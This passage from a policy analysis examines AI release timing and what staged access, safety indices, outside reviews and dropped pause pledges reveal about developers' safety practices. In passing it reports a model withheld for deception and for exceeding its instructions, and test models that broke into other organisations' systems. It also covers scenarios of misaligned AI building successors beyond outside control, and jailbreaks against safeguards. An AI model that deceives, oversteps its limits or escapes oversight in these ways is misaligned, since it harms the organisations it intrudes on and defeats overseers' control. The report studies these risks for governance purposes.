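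It is unclear how much the AI Act contributed to the change. Anthropic agreed to provide access two months before the Commission gained its powers under the Act, and the access came about five weeks after. The threat of using those powers may have helped, as may ordinary diplomacy. Britain's experience shows that a government can get early access without any such law if it has expert testers whom developers find useful.

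American law also delayed European access. The US order of June 12 cut off European security teams that had joined Project Glasswing only ten days earlier, and they were still without Mythos 5 at the end of June. This interruption, the teams' longest of the year, may explain part of the EU's wait until September.

Ordinary European customers did better, getting Fable 5 back on the same day as Americans, according to the Center for AI Safety. GPT-5.6, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 each had a single date for general availability, with no sign of a later one for Europe. Europeans probably got all three on the first day, even though the AI Act's duties were by then in force. This is a clear change from 2023, when neither Bard nor Claude was available in the EU at first.

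Personal agents are a partial exception. Meta's Muse, which acts on a user's behalf, reached the EU in December, about three months after Americans and Canadians could first sign up (Vegvari, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*). An agent that reads people's messages and uses their accounts raises more questions about personal data than a chatbot does, so the GDPR is a plausible reason for the delay. Meta might equally have wanted to start with its home market.

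### Caution, legal exposure or bargaining

A company that feared its model would be used for cyberattacks or biological weapons would have little reason to withhold it only from Europe, since someone in Texas can use a model to attack a hospital in Lyon. A developer that sells a model in the United States for months before selling it in the EU evidently doesn't think it is too dangerous for the public. None of the regional delays in the table is therefore good evidence of caution about such attacks.

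Privacy is different because users' rights depend on where they are. Google improved Bard's privacy controls before its European launch, and OpenAI improved ChatGPT's before returning to Italy. Europeans benefited from both changes, but regulators had demanded them. The changes are better evidence of the regulators' care than of the companies', especially since both companies had already launched elsewhere without them.

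Legal risk explains the pattern much better. Apple's features arrived on Macs before iPhones, and ChatGPT went offline in the one country whose regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing data. Companies also launched in Britain before the EU, even though the two have very similar privacy rules. This suggests that the companies were responding to particular regulators and to uncertainty about what those regulators would accept.

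Bargaining is harder to prove because it looks much like legal exposure. A company that fears a fine will withhold its product and complain about the law, but so will one that could comply and hopes disappointed customers will pressure politicians. It helps to check whether the company eventually launches without getting what it asked for. Meta did so with its assistant, as did Apple with the first version of Apple Intelligence, although the DMA was still in force. Both may have exaggerated the obstacle or needed the time to work out how to comply. The dispute over Siri AI looks the most like bargaining, since Apple and the EU were openly trading proposals and blame.

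Since August 2025, a quick European launch may be a better sign of safety culture than a delayed one. A developer that has signed the Code must finish a risk assessment and send the AI Office a report before it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. A signatory that launches everywhere except Europe can put this off. The report may still be poor, and the AI Office must keep confidential information in it secret, so outsiders can't easily tell a careful assessment from a hasty one.

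## What restricted early access gains and costs

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to large American companies about five months before EU bodies could use it. The companies got a head start over attackers, while European public systems lacked that protection. Whether restricted early access is worthwhile depends mainly on how much the chosen users can repair before attackers get a similar model, and on what everyone else loses by waiting.

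### Starting with a few users

A staged release lets a developer watch a small group use a model, then correct faults before millions of people encounter them. It adds little if the developer's tests reliably find dangerous abilities and its safeguards hold. A model that is only slightly better than those already on sale doesn't need much staging either.

Staging matters most when a model is a big improvement and the developer's tests or safeguards are weak. Safeguards were still fairly weak in 2026, when British testers found jailbreaks for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within hours. A developer can also withhold some tools, such as fine-tuning or the software that lets the model work alone for long periods, until it has seen how people use the basic version.

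Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, treat the first stage as an experiment. They consider a regulator who doesn't know how harmful a new algorithm will be and can't observe what its developer expects. Taxing the harm isn't enough, because a developer who wrongly believes the product is safe will release it anyway. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial in a controlled setting, then use any trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw the product. The trial is useful only if a bad result can stop the release. Moonshot's 12-day hosted stage for Kimi K3.1 Pro was a poor trial here, because the company had already promised the weights by a fixed date.

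### A bank, an attacker and a window

Staging can also give defenders time to fix software before attackers get the same tool. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyses this using a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. Policymakers choose how long the bank has the AI model to itself (the exclusive window) and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for (its liability).

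The early access window gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability gives it a reason to use that time. Gans finds that partial liability can be better than making the bank pay for all the harm. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws will hurry to find one first, so the bank's extra spending on repairs can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window weakens this effect because the bank can do more before the attacker gets access. Full liability is best if the window is long enough, but a long window also delays everyone else's access to the model.

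In Gans's analysis, the best policy can be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately. Roughly, immediate release makes sense when broad access is worth a lot and a window would prevent little harm, and withholding makes sense in the opposite case. The more valuable broad access is, the stronger the case for a short window and weak liability. If AI makes both players better at finding flaws, staging becomes the best choice in more situations, but the window need not get longer. These results assume that the bank starts with little exposure to attack, which may not be true of a hospital with decades-old software.

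An early-access program may give a company months to fix its software without giving it much reason to hurry, because the AI developer controls how long early access lasts but not who pays for a breach, which courts and lawmakers decide. Lawfare made a similar point about Project Glasswing, arguing that "a head start means nothing if squandered" and calling for a large effort to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into usable tools and distribute them widely.

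### Why equal access can favour attackers

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds the AI developer as a third player alongside the attacker and the defender. The developer can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides. The defender has more work than the attacker. It has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and once a patch is out, can work backwards from the patch instead of searching for the flaw.

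The game proceeds in weekly rounds, and each side's chance of completing a step in a round depends on its AI model. With the chances that Landolt and colleagues use for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to produce an exploit, and a defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so on average the patch comes first.

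Giving both sides a better model does little to help the defender. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview in the game, attacks became more frequent and the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release. The best early-access period was 24 weeks when there were two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when there was one.

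Both figures are estimates. Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances by asking a language model to play five security experts, and they picked a value for what a delay costs a developer because they had no data on it. The game assumes a single developer, at most three flaws and no safeguards on the public model. When they varied the chances, giving defenders early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, but they caution that the game can't determine an exact duration. It gives a good reason for giving defenders access first, but only a very rough idea of how long their early access should last.

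### How long to wait

A simpler calculation shows what the best delay depends on. (This illustration is the author's own, with made-up values for harm and benefit.) Suppose that opening a model to everyone would at first do harm worth *h* a day, and that this harm falls at a steady rate *r* as people fix flaws. After *D* days, it has fallen to *h* × e^(−*rD*) a day. Broad access is worth *b* a day to ordinary users. Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as that day's harm would exceed the benefit, so the best delay is the one at which the two are equal:

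*D* = ln(*h*/*b*) / *r*

The table assumes that the harm starts at four times the benefit.

| Speed of repair | *r* per day | Best delay | Flaws closed by a 14-day hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.05 | 28 days | 50% |
| Average repair time of 63 days | 0.016 | 87 days | 20% |
| Slow | 0.005 | 277 days | 7% |

The 63 days is an average for the software industry that Landolt and colleagues took from the security firm Edgescan.

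The best delay depends much more on the speed of repair than on the size of the danger. It is ten times as long if repairs take ten times as long, but less than three times as long if the model is ten times as harmful. The 13-day holds on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon could have given defenders a useful head start only if repairs were fast. Open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported more slowly than even the rate in the last row.

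Good safeguards shorten the best delay because they reduce *h*, so staging matters most for a developer with weak safeguards. If safeguards prevent half the harm, the best delay falls from 28 days to 14 in the fast case and from 277 to 139 in the slow one. If they prevent three quarters of it, the harm on the first day is no greater than the benefit, so there is no reason to wait.

Waiting also stops helping once a rival's comparable model is publicly available, because attackers can use that model instead. If this happens on day 60, the best delay in the slow case drops from 277 days to 60, when defenders have closed only about 26% of the flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a 277-day delay would have been too long even without an earlier rival.

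The formula leaves out the possibility that release speeds up repairs. If thousands more defenders would start fixing flaws once they had the model, keeping it from them makes *r* smaller, and the best delay is shorter than the table suggests. Supporters of broad access think this effect is large.

### Evidence from Project Glasswing

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk measured how early access to Mythos Preview affected 13 companies and organisations. He compared the flaws they published in the six months before and after the launch with those published by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules bar from its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the early-access group's disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The number of published flaws found by their own security teams rose from about four a month per firm before access to 32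 afterwards. The increase was largest for the flaws that could do the most damage.

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison, since most are much smaller and they publish flaws under different rules. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and the statistical support for it was weak. That comparison had to end in May, before other organisations joined the project, so it may have missed later gains. The head start probably helped companies find more flaws, but the 120% figure may be too high.

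The evidence on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. This share later fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to the large firms outside China. The share fell because the Glasswing firms were publishing many more flaws that attackers didn't exploit.

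If the head start works, attackers should eventually exploit fewer flaws before anyone publishes them. Mosk found no such fall, but the Glasswing firms have only about four of these cases a month, and attackers had probably developed most of the early exploits before the launch. The results are better evidence on whether publishing so many flaws helps attackers, because they rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, though not a smaller increase.

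Companies repaired reported flaws about as quickly as before, which suggests that the extra work didn't overwhelm them. But Mosk could measure repair speed only for flaws that had become public. There were roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, while the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. His data could therefore leave out a large backlog of repairs.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

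OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for early release because the company now believes AI abilities grow gradually. If so, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from people using the current one, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI therefore concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If dangerous AI instead arrived in a single jump, developers could only practise for it by treating today's weaker systems with extra caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2.

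Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that its approach favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The GPT-2 release partly supports his complaint about history, because OpenAI studied each version of that model before releasing the next, which is also learning by deployment. His point about the burden of proof matters more, because evidence of a new danger can take months to appear, as it did for some of GPT-4's abilities. A developer that withholds a model only when it has proof of danger may therefore release the model before that proof appears.

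OpenAI allows for this to some extent. It says it may limit a model to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks become unacceptable, and it later restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions in this way. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much evidence of danger a developer needs before it restricts a model. The gradual view is weakest when a model is much more capable than anything people have used before, because people can learn less about it from using older models.

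Developers can also learn from use without opening a model to everyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, and that the company paused access until it had better safeguards. OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, but it equally supports starting with a small group. A small group can still miss a fault. The users who tried ChatGPT's flattering update before its launch in 2025 seemed to like it.

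The argument for broad release has a longer history in computer security. Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* compares the restrictions with the fights over encryption in the 1990s and over hacking tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. Each time, people feared that the technology would help attackers, and Saxe writes that the argument that it helped defenders won because it was correct. This history is useful evidence against assuming the worst. But a Metasploit user needs some skill and an existing exploit, while Mythos Preview wrote new exploits for engineers with no security training, so it could enable many more attackers than the older tools did.

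### Rivalry and compulsory waiting periods

Competition makes it harder for a single company to wait. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, analyses two firms whose models get better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets a larger market share. Both would prefer more time, but each expects the other to launch first if it waits, so both release earlier than is best for society.

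Qi finds that requiring all firms to wait before releasing a model can backfire, because they can respond by declaring it finished sooner. Suppose that both firms would have released their models after 12 months of work, and a government then requires a three-month wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it. The firms now declare their models finished after nine months, so the public still gets them in month 12, but with three months' less work done on them. Qi finds that a minimum safety standard does better, because a firm can't meet it just by finishing earlier.

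This result depends on firms being unable to improve a model while they wait. In 2026, Anthropic made changes before returning Fable 5 to sale, and OpenAI made changes before releasing GPT-5.6 broadly. Qi also assumes that a better model does less harm, which is often untrue when the improvement is in hacking skills. The warning applies best to a review that requires the developer to freeze both the model and its safeguards.

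### The gap between internal and public models

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, makes a different argument for early release. Its summer 2026 post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, is mainly about a developer using AI to build its next AI. If the first system has harmful goals, or serves a small group of people, it may build a more powerful successor with the same goals or loyalties. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, outsiders may be unable to stop it. Testing before public release would then come too late, because the dangerous step was letting the first system do the research.

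Delaying public release can make this worse if the developer keeps using the model. Its staff gain experience and speed up their work while outsiders still judge AI by weaker models. Policymakers may not realise how fast AI is improving, and outside safety researchers can't study the best systems. The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows down development and its own use. In the post's view, it would have been better for Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training. Anthropic's staff were widely using a model of that class about 127 days before the public got lasting access to one.

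A public release gives attackers the model too, and *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It is less sure about the effect over the next one to five years, because gradual releases help people discover risks, and a long delay followed by a big jump could leave society unprepared. It also rates the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models as quite low. Someone worried about ordinary cyberattacks, which can do serious damage without being catastrophic, could reasonably put more weight on the short term.

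Another reply is that rival developers can use a public model to speed up their own AI research. The post calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release and suggests blocking such use, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. But such a block would leave the developer with a research tool that nobody else has, which is the gap that release was supposed to close. Unless the developer also limits its own use, it has to either help its rivals go faster or keep the advantage to itself.

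Early release may only briefly close the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones, because the company may already be testing a better model. Developers can keep outsiders better informed by publishing what their internal models can do, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos Preview. Reading a system card is less convincing than using the model, but it lets governments prepare without giving attackers access.

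### Who benefits from limited access

Restricted access lets a private company decide who gets better protection. The R Street Institute warned that banks, hospitals and utilities are more vulnerable the longer they wait for the best tools, while attackers keep trying to get or build their own. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argued that limited releases could concentrate power over AI. Mosk compares Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control set by a company instead of a government.

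Some of the benefit reached software outside Project Glasswing. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers, many of whom earn money by reporting flaws to companies. Compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They seem to have moved to software where they weren't competing with Mythos Preview. This is limited help for the companies left out, because part of the change may continue an earlier trend and most of these researchers find only a few flaws a year.

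A developer can reduce the concentration by admitting many more defenders, though it still decides who counts as one. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed that developers block a model's dual-use functions for most users and unlock them for verified security researchers and academics, with identity checks and closer monitoring. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follows roughly this pattern. Restriction then does much less harm, because ordinary customers get nearly everything else the model can do.

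### Dangers that staging doesn't reduce

Restricted early access is valuable when defenders can use the head start to fix something. They can patch a browser in a few weeks, but can't make people immune to a new virus in that time. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the public might be almost as exposed after a 60-day delay as without one. Having the model refuse dangerous requests makes more sense in this case, and *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that refusals in biology harm defenders less than refusals in cybersecurity.

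Other harms depend on scale or build up slowly. A release to a few hundred selected companies can't show how millions of teenagers will treat a chatbot, or how much spam people will produce with it. Giving security firms early access also does little to prepare for these harms, because the harms affect other people.

Restricting customers' access to a model doesn't by itself limit its use inside the company that built it. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and a longer wait before public release wouldn't have prevented either incident. If a developer delays the launch without restricting its own use, its staff may spend longer working with a dangerous model.

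## Whether release pace tracks safety practice

Since 2019, developers have held models back for 12 days to 22 months, giving reasons that ranged from spam to national security.

| Release | Who decided | Stated reason | Length of hold | First users | What changed meanwhile | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | Fake news, spam, impersonation | 264 days | Anyone, with a smaller model | Research on misuse; others copied the model | Publicity |
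| Bard (2021–23) | Google | Unreliable answers | 22 months | Waiting list in two countries | ChatGPT launched | Protecting the search business |
| Claude (2022–23) | Anthropic | Fear of a race, safety testing | 7 to 12 months | Business partners | ChatGPT launched | Unfinished product |
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | OpenAI | Safety testing | About 7 months | Expert testers, then Bing users | Model refused more harmful requests | Ordinary development time |
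| gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI | More safety tests | 25 days after the second postponement | Everyone at once | Further safety tests | Unfinished model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic | Cyberattacks | 63 days, until Fable 5 | About 50 organisations, later 200 | Some patches, new classifiers | Publicity, too little computing power |
| Claude Fable 5, suspension (2026) | US Commerce Department | National security | 19 days | Approved US organisations, with Mythos 5 only | New classifier | Officials' quarrel with Anthropic |
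| GPT-5.6 (2026) | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Uncertainty about a large jump in ability | 13 days | About 20 companies | Government tests, unspecified changes | Fear of a forced withdrawal |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Google | More testing, head start for defenders | 13 days | Cyber defenders | Nothing known | Federal review |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | OpenAI | Deception, exceeding instructions | Never released | None | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it after 50 days | Poor product |
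| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights (2026) | Moonshot | None given for the wait | 12 days | App and API customers | Nothing known | Selling hosted access |

The holds on Bard, Claude and GPT-4 are measured from when the model existed, while most of the others are measured from a public announcement. The 2026 holds would be weeks longer if measured from first internal use.

The early holds were much longer than the recent ones, although the early models were far less dangerous. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for 264 days because it might write convincing spam. Google built Argon partly for cybersecurity work and held it for 13 days. Developers in 2026 had better tests and safeguards than OpenAI had in 2019, but also closer rivals, so they had both good and bad reasons to move faster. The length of holds in different years is therefore weak evidence of who was more careful.

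As far as is known, none of these developers said in advance which test result would end the delay. ChatGPT's launch removed much of the reason for withholding Bard and Claude, and copies of GPT-2 made the last part of that model's delay pointless.

The biggest difference is who decided when to release. Until June 2026 developers set their own dates. Of the five holds since then, the US government ordered one and requested another, and Google was taking part in a federal review during a third. The other two, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Moonshot's short wait, had no known government involvement. The Center for AI Safety noted that the limits on GPT-5.6 mirrored the earlier directive on Fable 5.

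### What the safety index measures

If release pace reflects safety practice, developers that hold models back should also do well when outsiders grade them on other things. The broadest set of grades is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and an optional company survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

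| Developer | Overall grade and score | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | F | D |
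| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | D- |

The grades fit the idea that slower developers are safer, but they can't independently confirm it because they may partly reflect the release decisions themselves. Anthropic had the longest hold of 2026 and the best grade, while xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report and failed. The panel considered evidence up to June 3, so it could have taken the restriction of Mythos Preview into account.

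The changes in grades since December are more useful. In April, Anthropic withheld a model from the public on safety grounds, its most cautious release decision in years, and its overall grade stayed at C+. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by about 0.02 points, so the fall may mean little. The institute doesn't publish the individual experts' grades, which would show how much they disagreed. The evidence also predates the 13-day holds by OpenAI and Google and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the index doesn't include Moonshot.

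The panel ranked Google third, although the long gap between its flagship models could have been read as a sign of caution. The Future of Life Institute says it's unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the company's executives agreeing.

The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and some panel members also run campaign groups, so the panel may grade more harshly than other experts would. Harsher grading would lower the grades more than it would change the ranking. All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that category, a D+.

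### Transparency is a different quality

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found three groups of developers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 out of 100. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

The transparency index measures how much a developer tells outsiders, including about its training data and energy use, so a developer's score doesn't show how careful its process is. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, but IBM doesn't have to decide whether to release a model that can break into company networks. DeepSeek is in the same group as Anthropic, although the safety panel gave DeepSeek a failing grade.

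Both indices place xAI and Mistral near the bottom and Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on every indicator where OpenAI did, except those on rewards for people who report faults and on the storage and deletion of users' data. But OpenAI had submitted a report on its own practices, as most companies did, while the researchers had to collect Anthropic's information themselves.

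All the companies in the middle group that the index had also scored in 2024 scored lower this time. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, though new indicators may explain some of the fall. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

They found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This is their most worrying finding for anyone who judges a release by its safety report. A model may do well on a test because it has seen similar questions in training, so a developer could hold a model for months, run every test it promised and still learn less about it than its report suggests.

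### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6, has examined Anthropic more closely than either index could. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on the models it had as of July 15. One of them was available only to its own staff and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low.

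Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

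A developer can have a good safety record without good safety practices. If a model can't do catastrophic harm, no catastrophe follows whether the developer holds it for two months or releases it at once. As models improve, developers can no longer rely on that inability, and preventing catastrophe depends on the safeguards that METR found less convincing.

METR's review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

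METR had much more access for a second review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare, which it can't do if the company takes months to recognise that a model has crossed it.

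Outside testing before Anthropic's releases has been brief. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged from these results, earlier trends and some information from Anthropic that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, on the day METR published this assessment. Evidently, nobody had developed hard enough tests for Mythos 5 in the 63 days since its predecessor, Mythos Preview, was announced.

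METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, without pay. It relied mostly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. OpenAI had imposed similar terms when METR tested GPT-5.6, so neither company's launch-day testing was fully independent.

Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would get company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over their risk analysis. But the company can still remove confidential information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment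 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the details could help other developers go faster.

That is a reasonable concern, since helping rivals speed up could be dangerous, but it's also what a company guarding trade secrets would want. METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing and describe some of it in general terms. Readers have to trust METR's conclusion because they can't check it, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

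### A lapse that no release date could show

The August Risk Report also disclosed a failure in Anthropic's safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in exchanges with the contractors who give feedback on its models. Anthropic also downgraded the verdict of its previous report, from February.

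Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and a company knows more about who they are, so the lapse may have done no harm. But biology is the field where Anthropic has been strictest with its customers. A company can apparently be very careful about what it sells and still overlook the same danger in its own operations for most of a year.

The public knows about this because Anthropic reported it. Other developers may have had similar lapses and said nothing, so counting known failures would penalise the companies that admit to them. The same problem applies to METR's criticisms, because no outside group has published a comparably close review of xAI, Meta or Moonshot, and such a review might not go better for them.

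### What staff say

The nuclear experts who coined the term "safety culture" thought judging it required asking people inside the organisation, but the public mostly hears about safety culture at AI developers from people who have just left.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than humans, resigned in May 2024, within days of GPT-4o's launch. He complained on X that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The complaint is fairly strong evidence because OpenAI largely accepted it, and it fits the *Washington Post*'s account of the rushed week of GPT-4o tests. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, but he made his criticism before he worked for a rival.

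In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. They may disagree less about the danger than about whether a responsible company would keep building AI, which no one can determine from a release schedule.

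David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), from Digital Market Reports, gives OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at about that time. OpenAI was in effect citing its release pace to answer a complaint about its habits. Robinson and OpenAI could both be right, because the cancellation shows that OpenAI stopped one model with serious faults, while Robinson was describing how the company works from day to day, which he was well placed to see.

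Testimony like this has limits. Three people are a tiny share of the companies' staff, and people who resign in protest are bound to be more critical than those who stay. Those who stay may own valuable shares, so their silence or praise isn't neutral either. Former employees often can't give details because of confidentiality agreements, which makes a word like "broken" hard to check.

The number of public resignations is a particularly poor measure for comparing companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a company without safety staff won't have any who resign in protest. It also found that Meta undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic get more criticism from departing staff partly because they hired many people who care about safety.

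### Promises to stop

Holding back a finished model affects only that model, whereas a written promise can bind a company in future cases. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The version it adopted in February 2026 contains no such promise.

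Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's description of the change. Calvin wrote that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. The new version instead requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports and update the analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

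Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. It also follows from his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. On that view, Anthropic could lose the influence that makes its caution useful if it promised to stop alone. But this argument can justify almost any speed, since there will always be a rival to keep up with.

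OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The company didn't cite the clause for any of the releases in the table.

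If several developers adopt such clauses, the least careful company sets the standard for the others, and a developer that expects a rival to lower its safeguards has less reason to invest in its own.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarised the safety panel's finding that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Panel member Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further and said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim overstates the evidence so far. The new policies permit releases that the old ones would have blocked, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after dropping its promise, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months after adding its clause.

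But withholding Mythos Preview from customers doesn't make up for the lost promise. Anthropic's old policy covered training, so it could have stopped the company from building a more dangerous model. The hold didn't restrict training, and Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview. The company also believed in April that it was several months ahead of its competitors. A promise to stop matters most when a company is behind and would lose customers by keeping it, and Anthropic hasn't been in that position since February.

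Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a high commercial cost. The others included supporting California's SB 53, applying strict biology filters and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He conceded that one could suggest ulterior motives for each. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were real, but thought other considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. A varied list is still more persuasive than any single delay, because a shortage of computing power, for example, might explain one item but not all.

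### How much one staged release proves

CSET's "Decoding Intentions" treated delaying a release as a costly signal, but delay is evidence of how careful a company is only to the extent that careful and careless companies delay at different rates.

Suppose 100 developers each have a new model that could be dangerous, and half of the developers are careful. If careful developers stage 90% of such releases, 45 of the 50 will do so. If careless ones stage 20%, perhaps for publicity or because they are short of chips, another 10 will. Careful developers would then account for 45 of the 55 staged releases, so someone who knew only that a developer had staged its release should raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to about 82%.

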